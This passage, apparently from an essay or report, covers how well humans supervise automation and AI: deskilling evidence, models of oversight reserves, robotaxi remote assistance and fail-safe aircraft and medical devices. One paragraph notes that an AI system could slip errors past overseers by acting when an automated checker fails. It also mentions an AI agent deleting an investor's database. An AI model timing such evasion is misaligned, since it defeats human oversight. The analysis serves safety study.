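If supervising a task and doing it are separate skills, there should be good performers who supervise badly and good supervisors who can't do the task. Finding only the first group would be weaker evidence, because supervising could still require the ability to do the task plus further skills, just as teaching algebra requires knowing algebra and how to teach.

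An experiment could test how task skill and training in supervision each affect oversight. Researchers would recruit people ranging from unskilled to expert at a task and measure how well each could do it. They would train a random half in supervising, have everyone oversee the same AI's work, and count the faults each person caught and the sound items they wrongly flagged. If the training helped the unskilled as much as the experts, an organisation could reasonably train overseers who had never learned the task. If it helped only the experts, it would be useful only as an addition to task skill. The faults would have to vary, because spotting a fictitious court case takes much less knowledge than spotting a bad legal argument.

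There is reasonable evidence that people who are good at a task can be bad at supervising its automation. It includes the pilots who were surprised by their own automation, the operators who gave a computer work they could have done better themselves, and the experienced drivers in Nottingham who failed to notice the car behind them. None of these cases is perfect. The pilots' errors come from accident histories, which leave out flights on which pilots monitored well, and the driving simulator study tested only announced handovers. Still, the cases come from different settings, and all suggest that competence at a task does not guarantee competence at supervising a machine that does it.

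There is much less evidence that people can supervise a task well when they cannot do it themselves. The pilots, the test drivers and the drivers in both road-safety studies could all do the task, and Faas and colleagues chose domain experts. Ground controllers supervise spacecraft that they cannot steer in real time, but they may understand the manoeuvres very well. Patriot crews are closer to supervisors who cannot do the task, because missiles approach too fast for people to manage the defence without automation. Their record is mixed.

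Sports coaches are perhaps the most encouraging comparison, since many direct players they could no longer match. Goodall and two economists, Lawrence Kahn and Andrew Oswald, studied coaches in the NBA, the American basketball league, and found that teams tended to win more under coaches who had been outstanding players. These coaches could not have taken over on the court, but they had once played at that level, unlike an overseer who never learned the task.

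## Does the ability to take over survive when the machine does the work?

A human fallback may have to take over a task, perhaps after years of watching a machine do it. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation removes the regular practice that keeps the human backup's skills fresh. Engineers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and deal with whatever it can't handle. Those cases tend to be rare and difficult. Bainbridge concluded that operators of automated systems need more training than before.

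Her argument implies that the problem gets worse as the machine gets better, because the operator takes over less often and so gets less practice. If the machine fails only once every few years, the operator gets almost none. Anthropic's 2025 study of its own engineers describes a similar "paradox of supervision", in which using AI well requires supervising it, and supervising it requires coding skills that heavy use of AI may erode. We can't tell from either argument how quickly a skill fades or which part of it fades first, and the evidence on both questions is mixed.

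### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a tool at the end of 2021. Because the tool ran only on some days, the researchers could compare unaided examinations from the three months before its arrival with those from the three months after.

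Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4 percent of the 648 later ones, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have changed over those months. The later patients were slightly younger and included more men. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but seasonal variation or other differences between the patients could still explain part of it. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

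It is also unclear what the doctors lost. Three months seems a short time to lose a skill after 27 years of practice. They may instead have grown used to the marks on the screen and looked less carefully on days without them. Patients would be no better off, but a doctor can correct a lapse of attention much faster than a lost skill.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. A Norwegian trial has since looked for the same effect and not found it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

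| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last phases. The inexperienced doctors' apparent gain nearly disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between the doctors, who did not all do the same share of the examinations in each phase. The results therefore show no clear sign that these doctors lost skill or learned much from the AI.

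The Norwegian trial is evidence against rapid deskilling, but it isn't conclusive. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a 24 percent fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12 percent rise, so a moderate loss of skill remains possible. They also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, and may never have relied on it. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, and one did only 14.

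The two studies could both be right. The Norwegian measure leaves out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas, which are generally more dangerous, hardly changed. Both results could occur if doctors had become less careful about small growths.

### What pilots keep and what they lose

Aviation has a longer record, which *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reviews. The paper cites simulator research by Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014), who found that airline pilots who rely on automation keep their skill at handling the controls better than the thinking skills they need to fly by hand, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and planning the next step.

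A 1998 review by Winfred Arthur and colleagues found a similar pattern in other kinds of work. Unused skills fade, and skills that depend on thinking or accuracy fade faster than physical ones. This is a problem for the oversight of AI, which consists almost entirely of thinking. Unlike a pilot, someone reviewing code or legal arguments has no physical skills to fall back on.

Long experience may not protect a skill either. In a 2016 study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, recent flying practice was a better predictor than total flying experience of how well they flew a precision approach by hand. This is a correlation, and pilots who fly well by hand may choose to do it more often. Still, it suggests that an organisation should ask when its overseers last did the task, not only how many years they have spent in the profession.

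### Learning to program with AI

A person can also become an overseer without ever having learned the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The programmers had 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. A random half could use an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

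The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67 percent, according to the summary by Anthropic, which supported the research. The AI group was not significantly faster. The largest gap was on debugging, the skill an overseer most needs. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own.

Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on what participants asked the AI to do. Four participants who left all the coding to it averaged 39 percent, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 percent. These groups are tiny, and because participants chose their own approach, stronger learners may have preferred to ask about concepts. The quiz also came right after the tasks, so it didn't measure what participants would remember months later.

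Other experiments from 2026 have found similar drawbacks. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game. Half used an agent that edited their code directly. The others used a chatbot that offered only short generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students with the agent produced better games but understood their own code much less well. When both groups then had to extend their games without the agent, those who had used it did only slightly better, despite starting from better code.

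Balepur and colleagues also found that novices with the agent submitted code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less. An employer who saw only the code could not have told which of them could oversee the agent. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026) describes another experiment, with 69 students, researchers and developers. Their median score on questions about the code they had produced fell from 100 percent without AI to 87.5 percent with it. They also completed more than twice as much of the task with AI.

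The results are mixed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took a test without AI. Those who had previously had access to an assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than those who had not, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who had asked the assistant to explain concepts gained most, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. In a set of trials with 1,222 participants, people who had used AI did worse on later unaided work, mainly those who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

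AI therefore seems able to help people learn a skill or prevent them from learning it, depending largely on whether they do the thinking themselves. Workplaces that reward finished output push people towards asking AI for solutions. But these experiments concern learning over minutes or weeks, and none followed skilled professionals long enough to show whether they lose a skill after years of delegating it.

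### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

An organisation can measure how much skill its overseers have kept with two numbers from signal detection theory. The *hit rate* is the share of faulty items an overseer flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound items they wrongly flag. The hit rate is not enough alone, because someone who flags everything catches every fault. The colonoscopy figures above are not hit rates, because nobody knows how many patients had a growth that the doctor missed.

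The theory supposes that every item gives the overseer some impression of how suspicious it is. Impressions of sound items scatter around an average in a bell curve. Impressions of faulty items scatter just as widely around a higher average, and the two curves overlap. The overseer sets a threshold and flags everything above it. *Sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

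d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is −1.645. An overseer who flags faulty and sound items equally often has a d′ of 0 and is only guessing. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate but leaves d′ unchanged, because the overseer flags more items without getting better at telling faulty ones from sound ones.

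### How a better checker can leave a weaker reserve

Gan and Gan use this measure in a mathematical model of an organisation whose staff review work with the help of an automated checker. The staff's skill fades by 15 percent each period unless practice or training replaces it. Both cost money, and practice also means doing some work by hand that the machine could do faster. The checker occasionally stops working for a while. The organisation foresees all this, bears the full harm of every error it misses, and chooses the amount of practice and training that minimises its total expected cost.

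The model's results below are for a weaker and a stronger checker at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. They come from a simulation with made-up settings, not from measurements in a real organisation.

| | Weaker checker | Stronger checker |
|---|---|---|
| Share of routine work kept for practice | 100% | 0% |
| Errors caught while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Errors caught when it first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |
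| One period later | 75.6% | 36.2% |
| Ten periods later | 77.8% | 71.5% |

While the stronger checker works, human skill adds very little, so the organisation saves money by letting most of it lapse. The model measures evidence in units of d′ squared and adds the staff's contribution to the checker's. The staff contribute 5.37 and the checker 2.25 when the checker is weaker, compared with 0.73 and 16 when it is stronger. When the checker fails, only the staff's 5.37 or 0.73 remains.

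We can calculate the staff's remaining sensitivity, d′, from the table. A hit rate of 21.5 percent corresponds to a z of −0.789, so d′ = −0.789 − (−1.645) ≈ 0.86. The staff can still tell faulty work from sound work a little, but at a strict threshold they miss most faults.

They could catch more errors by accepting more false alarms. If they accept false alarms on 20 percent of sound items, where z is −0.842, the z of the hit rate becomes 0.856 − 0.842 = 0.014, so they catch 50.6 percent of errors. Suppose they review 1,000 items, of which 20 are faulty. At the stricter setting they would catch about 4 of the 20 and wrongly hold up 49 sound items. At the looser one they would catch about 10 and wrongly hold up 196. The looser setting may be better if the work can wait for the checker to return, but not if every delay causes harm.

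Over a long run of working and interrupted periods, the organisation with the stronger checker misses 8.8 percent of errors and the one with the weaker checker misses 15.0 percent, so the model does not imply that organisations should avoid good checkers. But with the stronger checker, the misses cluster in the interruptions. This may be acceptable if errors arrive at random. An AI system trying to get something past its overseers, however, would do best to act just as the checker failed, if it could choose its moment, because the staff then miss 78.5 percent of errors. Gan and Gan do not model such a system, though they point out that a strategic attacker would choose that moment.

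An organisation could instead require its staff to always be able to catch at least half of the errors unaided. In the model, this requirement raises costs by about 15 percent for the organisation with the stronger checker. It adds nothing for the other organisation, which already keeps enough skill. So a company that minimises its expected costs may not meet such a standard unless somebody imposes it.

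The model's results depend on assumptions that may not hold. One is that a checker's evidence substitutes for human skill, but some tools make an expert's interpretation more valuable. Another is that the organisation notices when the checker fails and starts rebuilding skill at once. If the failure went unnoticed, staff would keep relying on the checker, and detection could stay low for much longer.

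### Why the reserve has to be larger than the need

Rebuilding skill also takes time. In a separate example, Gan and Gan suppose that an organisation needs a skill level of 1 to meet its target, that skill fades by 10 percent each period, and that training begun when the checker fails takes four periods to have any effect. The staff have to make four decisions before the training takes effect, the first of them immediately.

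If they start with a skill level of exactly 1, they are good enough for the first decision but have only 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 for the next three. To still have a skill level of 1 at the fourth decision, after three rounds of fading, they must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.372. Their skill then falls to 1.235, 1.111 and finally 1, just as the new training arrives.

The time unit and the rate of fading are again hypothetical. At the 15 percent loss in the model above, the organisation would need a starting level of about 1.63. It would need less if trainees were already on their way, if outside experts could arrive sooner, or if checking by hand during the interruption kept the staff in practice. But retraining people after a failure would not help them with decisions they must make before the training works.

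### Practice floors and who can use them

The main remedy is a *practice floor*, a minimum amount of practice a person must do to stay qualified. Gan and Gan describe the rule for licensed nuclear reactor operators in the United States, who must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter to keep active status. Anyone who works less than this must do 40 hours of the job under supervision before returning. Operators also take an operating test every year and rehearse certain abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary.

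The rule for American airline pilots is less demanding. They must have made three take-offs and three landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. This probably does more to maintain pilots' handling skills than their thinking skills, which Casner and colleagues found more likely to fade. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator, cited an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the regulator was poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew by hand.

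A hospital could set a minimum share of scans that its radiologists must read unaided. If they looked at the AI's reading only afterwards, they would get practice and patients would still benefit from the AI. This is harder with colonoscopy, where the AI works during the examination. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points, so a doctor who practises without it may miss adenomas that it would have helped find. Simulators could supply some of the practice, though they may not reproduce the full variety of real cases. For both scans and colonoscopies, the hospital would still have to test whether the practice was enough.

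A practice floor can only preserve a skill that someone already has. Reactor operators and airline pilots qualify first, and the floor then slows or prevents the decline of their skills. Lemkin, the investor whose database the AI agent deleted, would have to learn to program before writing code one day a week could maintain his skill. In Gan and Gan's example, people without specialist training catch 12.6 percent of errors at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, and preserving that ability perfectly would be of little use. If no available person can do a task, nobody can practise it or teach it to others.

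Practice rules also depend on newcomers who have learned the work. Today's senior engineers and doctors mostly learned their jobs before AI could do much of them, and they will retire. If their juniors learn the way the lowest-scoring programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment did, a firm could keep its practice rule and eventually have nobody with the skills the rule is meant to preserve.

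## What replaced the driver in cars for people who cannot drive?

Driverless taxis, or robotaxis, can carry people who never learned to drive because passengers have no part in the driving. A rule requiring drivers to practice would not help these people.

The makers of these Level 4 cars limit the *operational design domain*, the conditions the car has to drive in, such as particular streets, types of road and weather. Within that domain, the car must reach a minimal risk condition by itself if something goes wrong. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, gives the example of a driverless truck that signals its remote staff for help and gets no answer. The truck then carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

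Interiano was replying to US Senator Edward Markey, who wrote to seven companies in February 2026 to ask how they use remote staff. In the reply, Waymo reported more than 400,000 paid trips a week in six American cities, with a fleet of over 3,000 vehicles. It also said that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas. If the company's own comparison is even roughly right, a car can be safer than a human driver even when nobody on board can take over.

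The driver's five abilities now belong partly to the car and partly to people outside it:

| | Level 2 car | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The driver | The car |
| Judge | The driver | The car, sometimes with advice from a remote agent |
| Stop | The driver | The car |
| Take over | The driver | The car keeps driving or pulls over; field staff may move it once it has stopped |
| Restore | Garages, insurers and hospitals | The same, with company staff coordinating |

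### How a car asks for help

In *remote assistance*, a person gives the car information or advice from a distance while the car keeps control of its own driving. In *remote driving*, the person operates the car. The companies' letters describe remote assistance in broadly similar terms:

1. The car meets something unclear, such as an unusual road closure, and sends a request. Waymo's agents do not watch the cars and wait for trouble. Motional's cars typically stop first, whereas a Waymo car keeps making its own decisions while it waits.
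2. At Waymo, software passes the request to a free agent with a certificate for that type of question.
3. The agent looks at the scene. Motional's agents see it through the car's outside cameras and sensors, along with the car's proposed plan.
4. The agent answers a question, approves the plan or suggests another path. At a blocked pick-up area, for example, a Motional agent might suggest two lane changes to get round the queue.
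5. The car decides whether to follow the advice. Waymo describes a car that delayed taking a suggested route because it had spotted a cyclist who was about to cross it.

A Waymo agent answers a car's request within seconds, then waits for a request from any other car. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers.

Tesla is the only one of the seven that allows remote driving. As a last resort, its agents may take direct control of a stationary car and drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla says this lets them get a car out of a bad position without waiting for somebody to come and move it. Waymo has built a more limited tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move onto the hard shoulder at 2 mph. This comes close to remote driving, but Waymo says it has never used the tool outside training.

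Connection delay is one reason to avoid remote driving. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels about 4 metres at 30 mph and 1.3 metres at 10 mph. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad.

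According to Markey's office, nobody has established how much delay would make remote assistance dangerous. Delay should matter less when the remote agent only advises the car, since the car does its own emergency braking. But the agent's answer can still be out of date if the scene changes while the agent is looking at it.

### Do the agents need to be able to drive?

Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time. About half of its agents work in the Philippines, where they must hold a local driving licence but not an American one. Markey's office objects that the rules of the road differ between countries, so a foreign licence is no substitute. Waymo replies that its agents advise and do not drive, and that it trains the overseas agents in local road rules. A team based entirely in the United States handles the most complex events, such as collisions.

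The other companies generally require an American driving licence, though Motional exempts a few agents who cannot get one because of a physical disability. This seems reasonable, since a person who cannot work the pedals may still know what a flashing red light means.

Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, disputes the claim that Waymo's remote agents do not drive. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he argues that an agent who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is doing part of the driving task. SAE International's definition of the dynamic driving task partly supports him, because it includes recognising what is on the road. Koopman suggests that a Waymo car may drop to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds while it asks for help.

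If so, the agent is an unusual Level 2 driver, who sees the road only when the car requests help and cannot brake. SAE International also has a separate term for remote assistance, which suggests that it does not regard all advice as driving. But Koopman is right that advice can determine what the car does. An agent who gives such advice needs some of a driver's knowledge, especially of signals and road rules, even if they never need a driver's skill with the controls.

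All seven companies declined to say how often their cars consult remote agents, so it is hard to tell how much the cars depend on this advice. Waymo wrote that the raw number is not material to understanding how well its system performs, and that publishing it would help competitors. Motional disclosed only that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6 percent, which does not show whether the total number of interactions rose or fell.

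Waymo's other figures give a rough upper limit on agents' time per trip. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week, or about 1.8 minutes per paid trip. That is too little to supervise whole journeys, but enough for several short consultations on every trip.

### The school bus in Austin

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a bus in Austin was picking up children with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator.

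The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the stop, three of them before the car sent its question, and nobody crashed.

The agent made a recognition error that probably had little to do with driving skill. Someone who has never driven can see whether a bus has flashing lights if they know what to look for. The NTSB does not mention whether the agent had a licence, though Waymo requires one and the agent was not overseas. The people in the other five vehicles presumably had licences too, but still passed the bus.

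The agent may have had a poor or outdated picture, misread the question, or answered too quickly. Waymo assesses its agents on handling time as well as correctness, which could encourage haste, but there is no evidence it did so here. The NTSB has not yet determined a cause. It opened its investigation in January 2026 and expected to take 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, so the final report would be due in early 2027.

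The car's own safeguard failed as well. Over the next two months or so, all seven companies assured Markey in their replies that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. This is plausible when the car can detect the hazard itself, like the cyclist in Waymo's example. In Austin, however, the car was asking about the very fact that made it dangerous to proceed, so it may have had little to check the answer against. Asking a second agent might have helped, or keeping the car stopped as long as it detected anything resembling a stop arm.

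Waymo's problems with school buses involved its software as well as remote advice. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator of vehicle safety, describes a software fault that could cause cars stopped for a bus to set off again before the bus had switched off its lights or pulled in its stop arm.

Waymo finished updating the software in November 2025, two months before the Austin case. A year later the regulator opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the update was adequate (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). According to the filing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), "a majority" of the known incidents occurred after the update. Waymo says it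 has received no citations since March. The filing does not establish how many of these incidents, if any, involved a wrong answer from an agent.

### California licenses remote drivers, not advisers

California lawmakers had to decide whether remote agents need a driving licence when they debated a bill called SB 1246. An early version would have required both advisers and remote drivers to work in the United States and hold a California licence. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* criticised applying the same rules to both, arguing that the two jobs are vastly different.

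In *SB 1246* (2026), its analysis of the bill, the Assembly Committee on Transportation argued that remote assistants should not need an American licence because they perform no part of the dynamic driving task. It recommended keeping a licence requirement for remote drivers.

The bill became law on 30 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2028. Remote drivers must be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026). The summary mentions no such requirement for remote assistants. Companies must maintain enough communications capacity for the most remote sessions they may have at once, and their remote staff must be able to help clear certain vehicles without manual controls. Zoox's letter refers to separate state rules on training.

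The law therefore depends heavily on where advice ends and driving begins. According to the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026), the June draft defined a remote driver as someone who performs part or all of the fallback in real time, including braking and steering. Under that definition, a Tesla agent who steered a car in California would need a licence, while an agent who answered a question about a school bus would not. This distinction makes sense if the purpose is to ensure that people can handle a car. It does nothing to prevent a mistake like the one in Austin, although a licence probably would not have prevented it either. A test of whether agents can read traffic signals correctly on a screen would be more relevant.

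An earlier version of the bill also required at least one remote worker for every five robotaxis. The Assembly Committee on Transportation cites a study by Bogg and Birrell in which people supervising automated vehicles did best with five. With only three, they tended to micromanage and to mistake normal driving for a problem. But the people in the study monitored vehicles continuously, whereas Waymo's agents answer requests from a queue. Waymo's 70 agents for 3,000 cars come to about one for every 43, though not all the cars are on the road at once. The committee recommended dropping the ratio, and the summary of the final law does not include one.

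### What a stopped car costs other people

A car that has stopped in a traffic lane may have reached a minimal risk condition and still be blocking an ambulance.

On 20 December 2025 a blackout hit San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes, according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive and demanded that the company take its cars off the streets. SEIU, the union that sponsored SB 1246, says the cars blocked fire engines and ambulances.

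Stopping may have been the right choice for each car on its own. But a company that relies on a small pool of people to get cars moving again depends on few cars needing help at once. A blackout affects many cars at the same time, and they all need help from the same agents and field staff. Human drivers would also have had trouble, but each car would have had someone inside who could move it.

In July 2026 the federal regulator wrote to developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). Conklin (2026), in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, written for an association of Californian cities, reports that California did not require companies to send anyone to the scene, so local emergency crews could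 be left to deal with the obstruction themselves.

Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds. SB 1246 also requires them to send a *local incident technician* immediately when, for example, a stopped car obstructs traffic or an emergency official asks for help. The technician must be able to move the car by hand or tow it. So the law requires a competent person to take over, but only after the car has stopped, when a delay is less likely to cause a crash.

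A car with no steering wheel, like the ones Zoox builds, is harder to move by hand. For commercial vehicles without manual controls, remote staff will have to be able to move the car as a firefighter directs, switch it off, or put it in neutral so that the firefighter can push it. Cities will be able to seek penalties of up to $10,000 per vehicle when a car blocks an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes, though a much shorter delay could be serious for someone waiting for an ambulance.

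## How do aircraft and medical devices protect users who cannot take over?

An airliner that develops a fault a few metres above a runway in fog cannot pull over as a robotaxi usually can, and its pilots may not see enough to land it themselves.

### Landing in fog

The two main types of automatic landing system differ in what happens after a fault. A *fail-passive* system detects the fault and hands control to the pilot without disturbing the aircraft's path. The pilot then has to land by hand or *go around* (climb away and try again). A *fail-operational* system has a second channel that can complete the landing.

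*CS AWO.B.CATIII.121 General* (2022), from the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, limits how often a fail-passive system may lose the ability to land once the aircraft is below the *decision height*, where the pilot must choose between landing and going around. The limit is one in every thousand approaches, which is acceptable only because a pilot is ready to act. The manufacturer therefore has to show that a manual go-around is safe from any point down to touchdown, typically by flying about ten of them. The manoeuvre should not need "exceptional piloting skill, alertness or strength". J3016, the standard for driver assistance, has no comparable limit on the skill a takeover may demand.

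The chance of losing an entire fail-operational system near the ground must be "extremely remote". The FAA's *AC 120-28D* (1999) defined the aircraft's *alert height* as the height above which the crew abandons the approach if a redundant part fails. Below it, the aircraft can land using the remaining parts. After that failure, the system is only fail-passive, so a second fault would still leave the landing to the pilot.

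The current American guidance, FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing*, requires an alert when a fault above the alert height leaves the system fail-passive. Below that height, the system must suppress the alert. The remaining channel can finish the landing, and an alert might prompt the pilot to intervene unnecessarily. EASA has a similar concern about head-up displays, which project flight information in front of the pilot. A faulty display must not lead the pilot to switch off a working autopilot and follow the display instead.

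### An aircraft that nobody could fly by hand

Airline pilots can fly the aircraft if the automation fails in good weather, but no pilot could have flown NASA's X-29, an experimental jet with forward-swept wings, without its computers. It was so unstable that the computers had to adjust its control surfaces with up to 40 commands a second, according to NASA (2021). The pilot decided where to go, but nobody could have learned to stabilise the aircraft by hand. If all the computers had failed, it would reportedly have broken up before the pilot could steady it or eject.

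The X-29 had three digital flight computers, which could check one another by "voting". In a simple form of voting, the system uses the middle of three values. If two computers command a control surface to move by 2.0 and 2.1 degrees, and a faulty third one commands 9 degrees, the system uses 2.1. The system can exclude a computer that keeps disagreeing with the others. Voting needs at least three computers because a disagreement between two doesn't show which one is wrong.

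If one digital computer failed, the other two took over. Each digital computer also had an analog backup, which processed continuous electrical signals and did not depend on the digital software.

### Why three computers may not be three times as safe

Redundancy works best when failures are independent, meaning that a fault in one computer does not make a fault in another more likely. In a *common-cause failure*, several computers fail at once for the same reason. For example, three computers that run the same faulty program may all make the same error, which a majority vote among them would not catch.

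Suppose an aircraft needs at least two of its three computers, and each computer fails on one flight in a thousand. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing two or more is 3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³, or about 3 in a million. Now suppose that 1 percent of each computer's failures come from a shared cause that disables all of them. That cause alone would disable every computer on 10 flights in a million, however many computers the aircraft carries.

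| Design | Loss of control per million flights |
|---|---|
| One computer | 1,000 |
| Three computers, independent failures | 3 |
| Three computers, 1% of failures shared | 13 |
| Five computers (three needed), 1% of failures shared | 10 |
| Three computers, 1% of failures shared, plus a different kind of backup | 0.013 |

These failure rates are invented, and the last row assumes that the backup fails independently once in a thousand times. Two extra computers hardly reduce the risk, because most of what remains comes from the shared cause. A backup of a different design reduces it far more.

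NASA had tried such a backup on an earlier aircraft, an F-8 fighter with digital flight controls. In *Mechanization of and Experience with a Triplex Fly-by-Wire Backup Control System*, Lock, Petersen and Whitman describe an analog backup that differed from the primary system and gave satisfactory handling. Six pilots made 42 flights in the programme. But systems with different designs can still share a weakness, such as a common power supply or a sensor that gives both the same wrong reading. EASA therefore requires special precautions to keep the redundant parts of a fail-operational landing system from disconnecting at the same time.

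### A button for the passenger

In a small aircraft with one pilot, the passengers may not know how to fly. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, sells an emergency system called Autoland that a passenger can start with a single button (Fliegerfaust, *Garmin Autoland system*). Autoland also starts automatically if the pilot stops responding, for example from lack of oxygen (AOPA, *King Air autolands in Colorado*, 2025). It then takes control of the aircraft, chooses an airport, informs air traffic control and lands.

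The passenger only has to notice that the pilot needs help and press an emergency button, which starts the automation. Emergency buttons on factory machines usually stop the machine, but stopping is not an option in the air.

Autoland's first reported emergency use was on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air B200 carrying two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. Autoland activated automatically and landed the aircraft safely near Denver, according to FLYING's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test*. Garmin confirmed the activation and the landing in a statement quoted in Thurber's *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (2025). The Federal Aviation Administration also said that the system had activated after the pilot lost contact with air traffic control, according to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely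 with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025).

The aircraft's operator said that both pilots had remained conscious and capable, according to Aviation A2Z's *Garmin Autoland Lands Plane But Pilots Were Not Incapacitated* (2025). After some initial confusion, they had chosen to leave Autoland on and monitor it because conditions were complex. Some early coverage, including AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation*, wrongly reported that Autoland had landed the plane because a pilot could no longer fly. American authorities were reviewing the event.

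This was a real emergency landing, but there were two people on board who could have taken over. It didn't test whether a frightened passenger would find the button and then leave the controls alone. One success is also weak evidence of reliability, since a system that failed half the time would have an even chance of succeeding on its first use. For now, confidence in Autoland has to come mainly from testing done before it went into service.

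### A shock only when the rhythm calls for one

Public defibrillators are for bystanders who have no medical training. In some cardiac arrests the heart quivers instead of pumping, a condition called ventricular fibrillation. An electric shock can end the fibrillation and allow a normal rhythm to return. But a shock won't restart a heart that has no electrical activity, and it can harm someone whose heart is beating normally. Clinicians learn to tell these cases apart by reading a trace of the heart's electrical activity, which most bystanders could not do.

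The defibrillator analyses the heart rhythm for the bystander. Recorded instructions tell the bystander to stick two pads to the patient's bare chest and then stand clear, because touching or moving the patient can disturb the signal. The pads pick up the heart's electrical activity, and software examines features such as the speed, size and regularity of the waves. If it finds a rhythm that a shock can treat, the device charges. Some models then deliver the shock after a warning, while others prompt the bystander to press a button.

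If an automated defibrillator finds no heart rhythm that a shock can treat, it withholds the shock even if the bystander presses the button. The instructions tell the bystander to continue chest compressions if the patient is not breathing normally, and the device checks the rhythm again a couple of minutes later. Manufacturers can test the software before sale on recorded rhythms that specialists have labelled.

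The bystander still has to notice the collapse, call an ambulance and attach the pads. The device makes only the judgment that needs medical training, and an ambulance crew takes over from both.

### An eye test that no doctor reads

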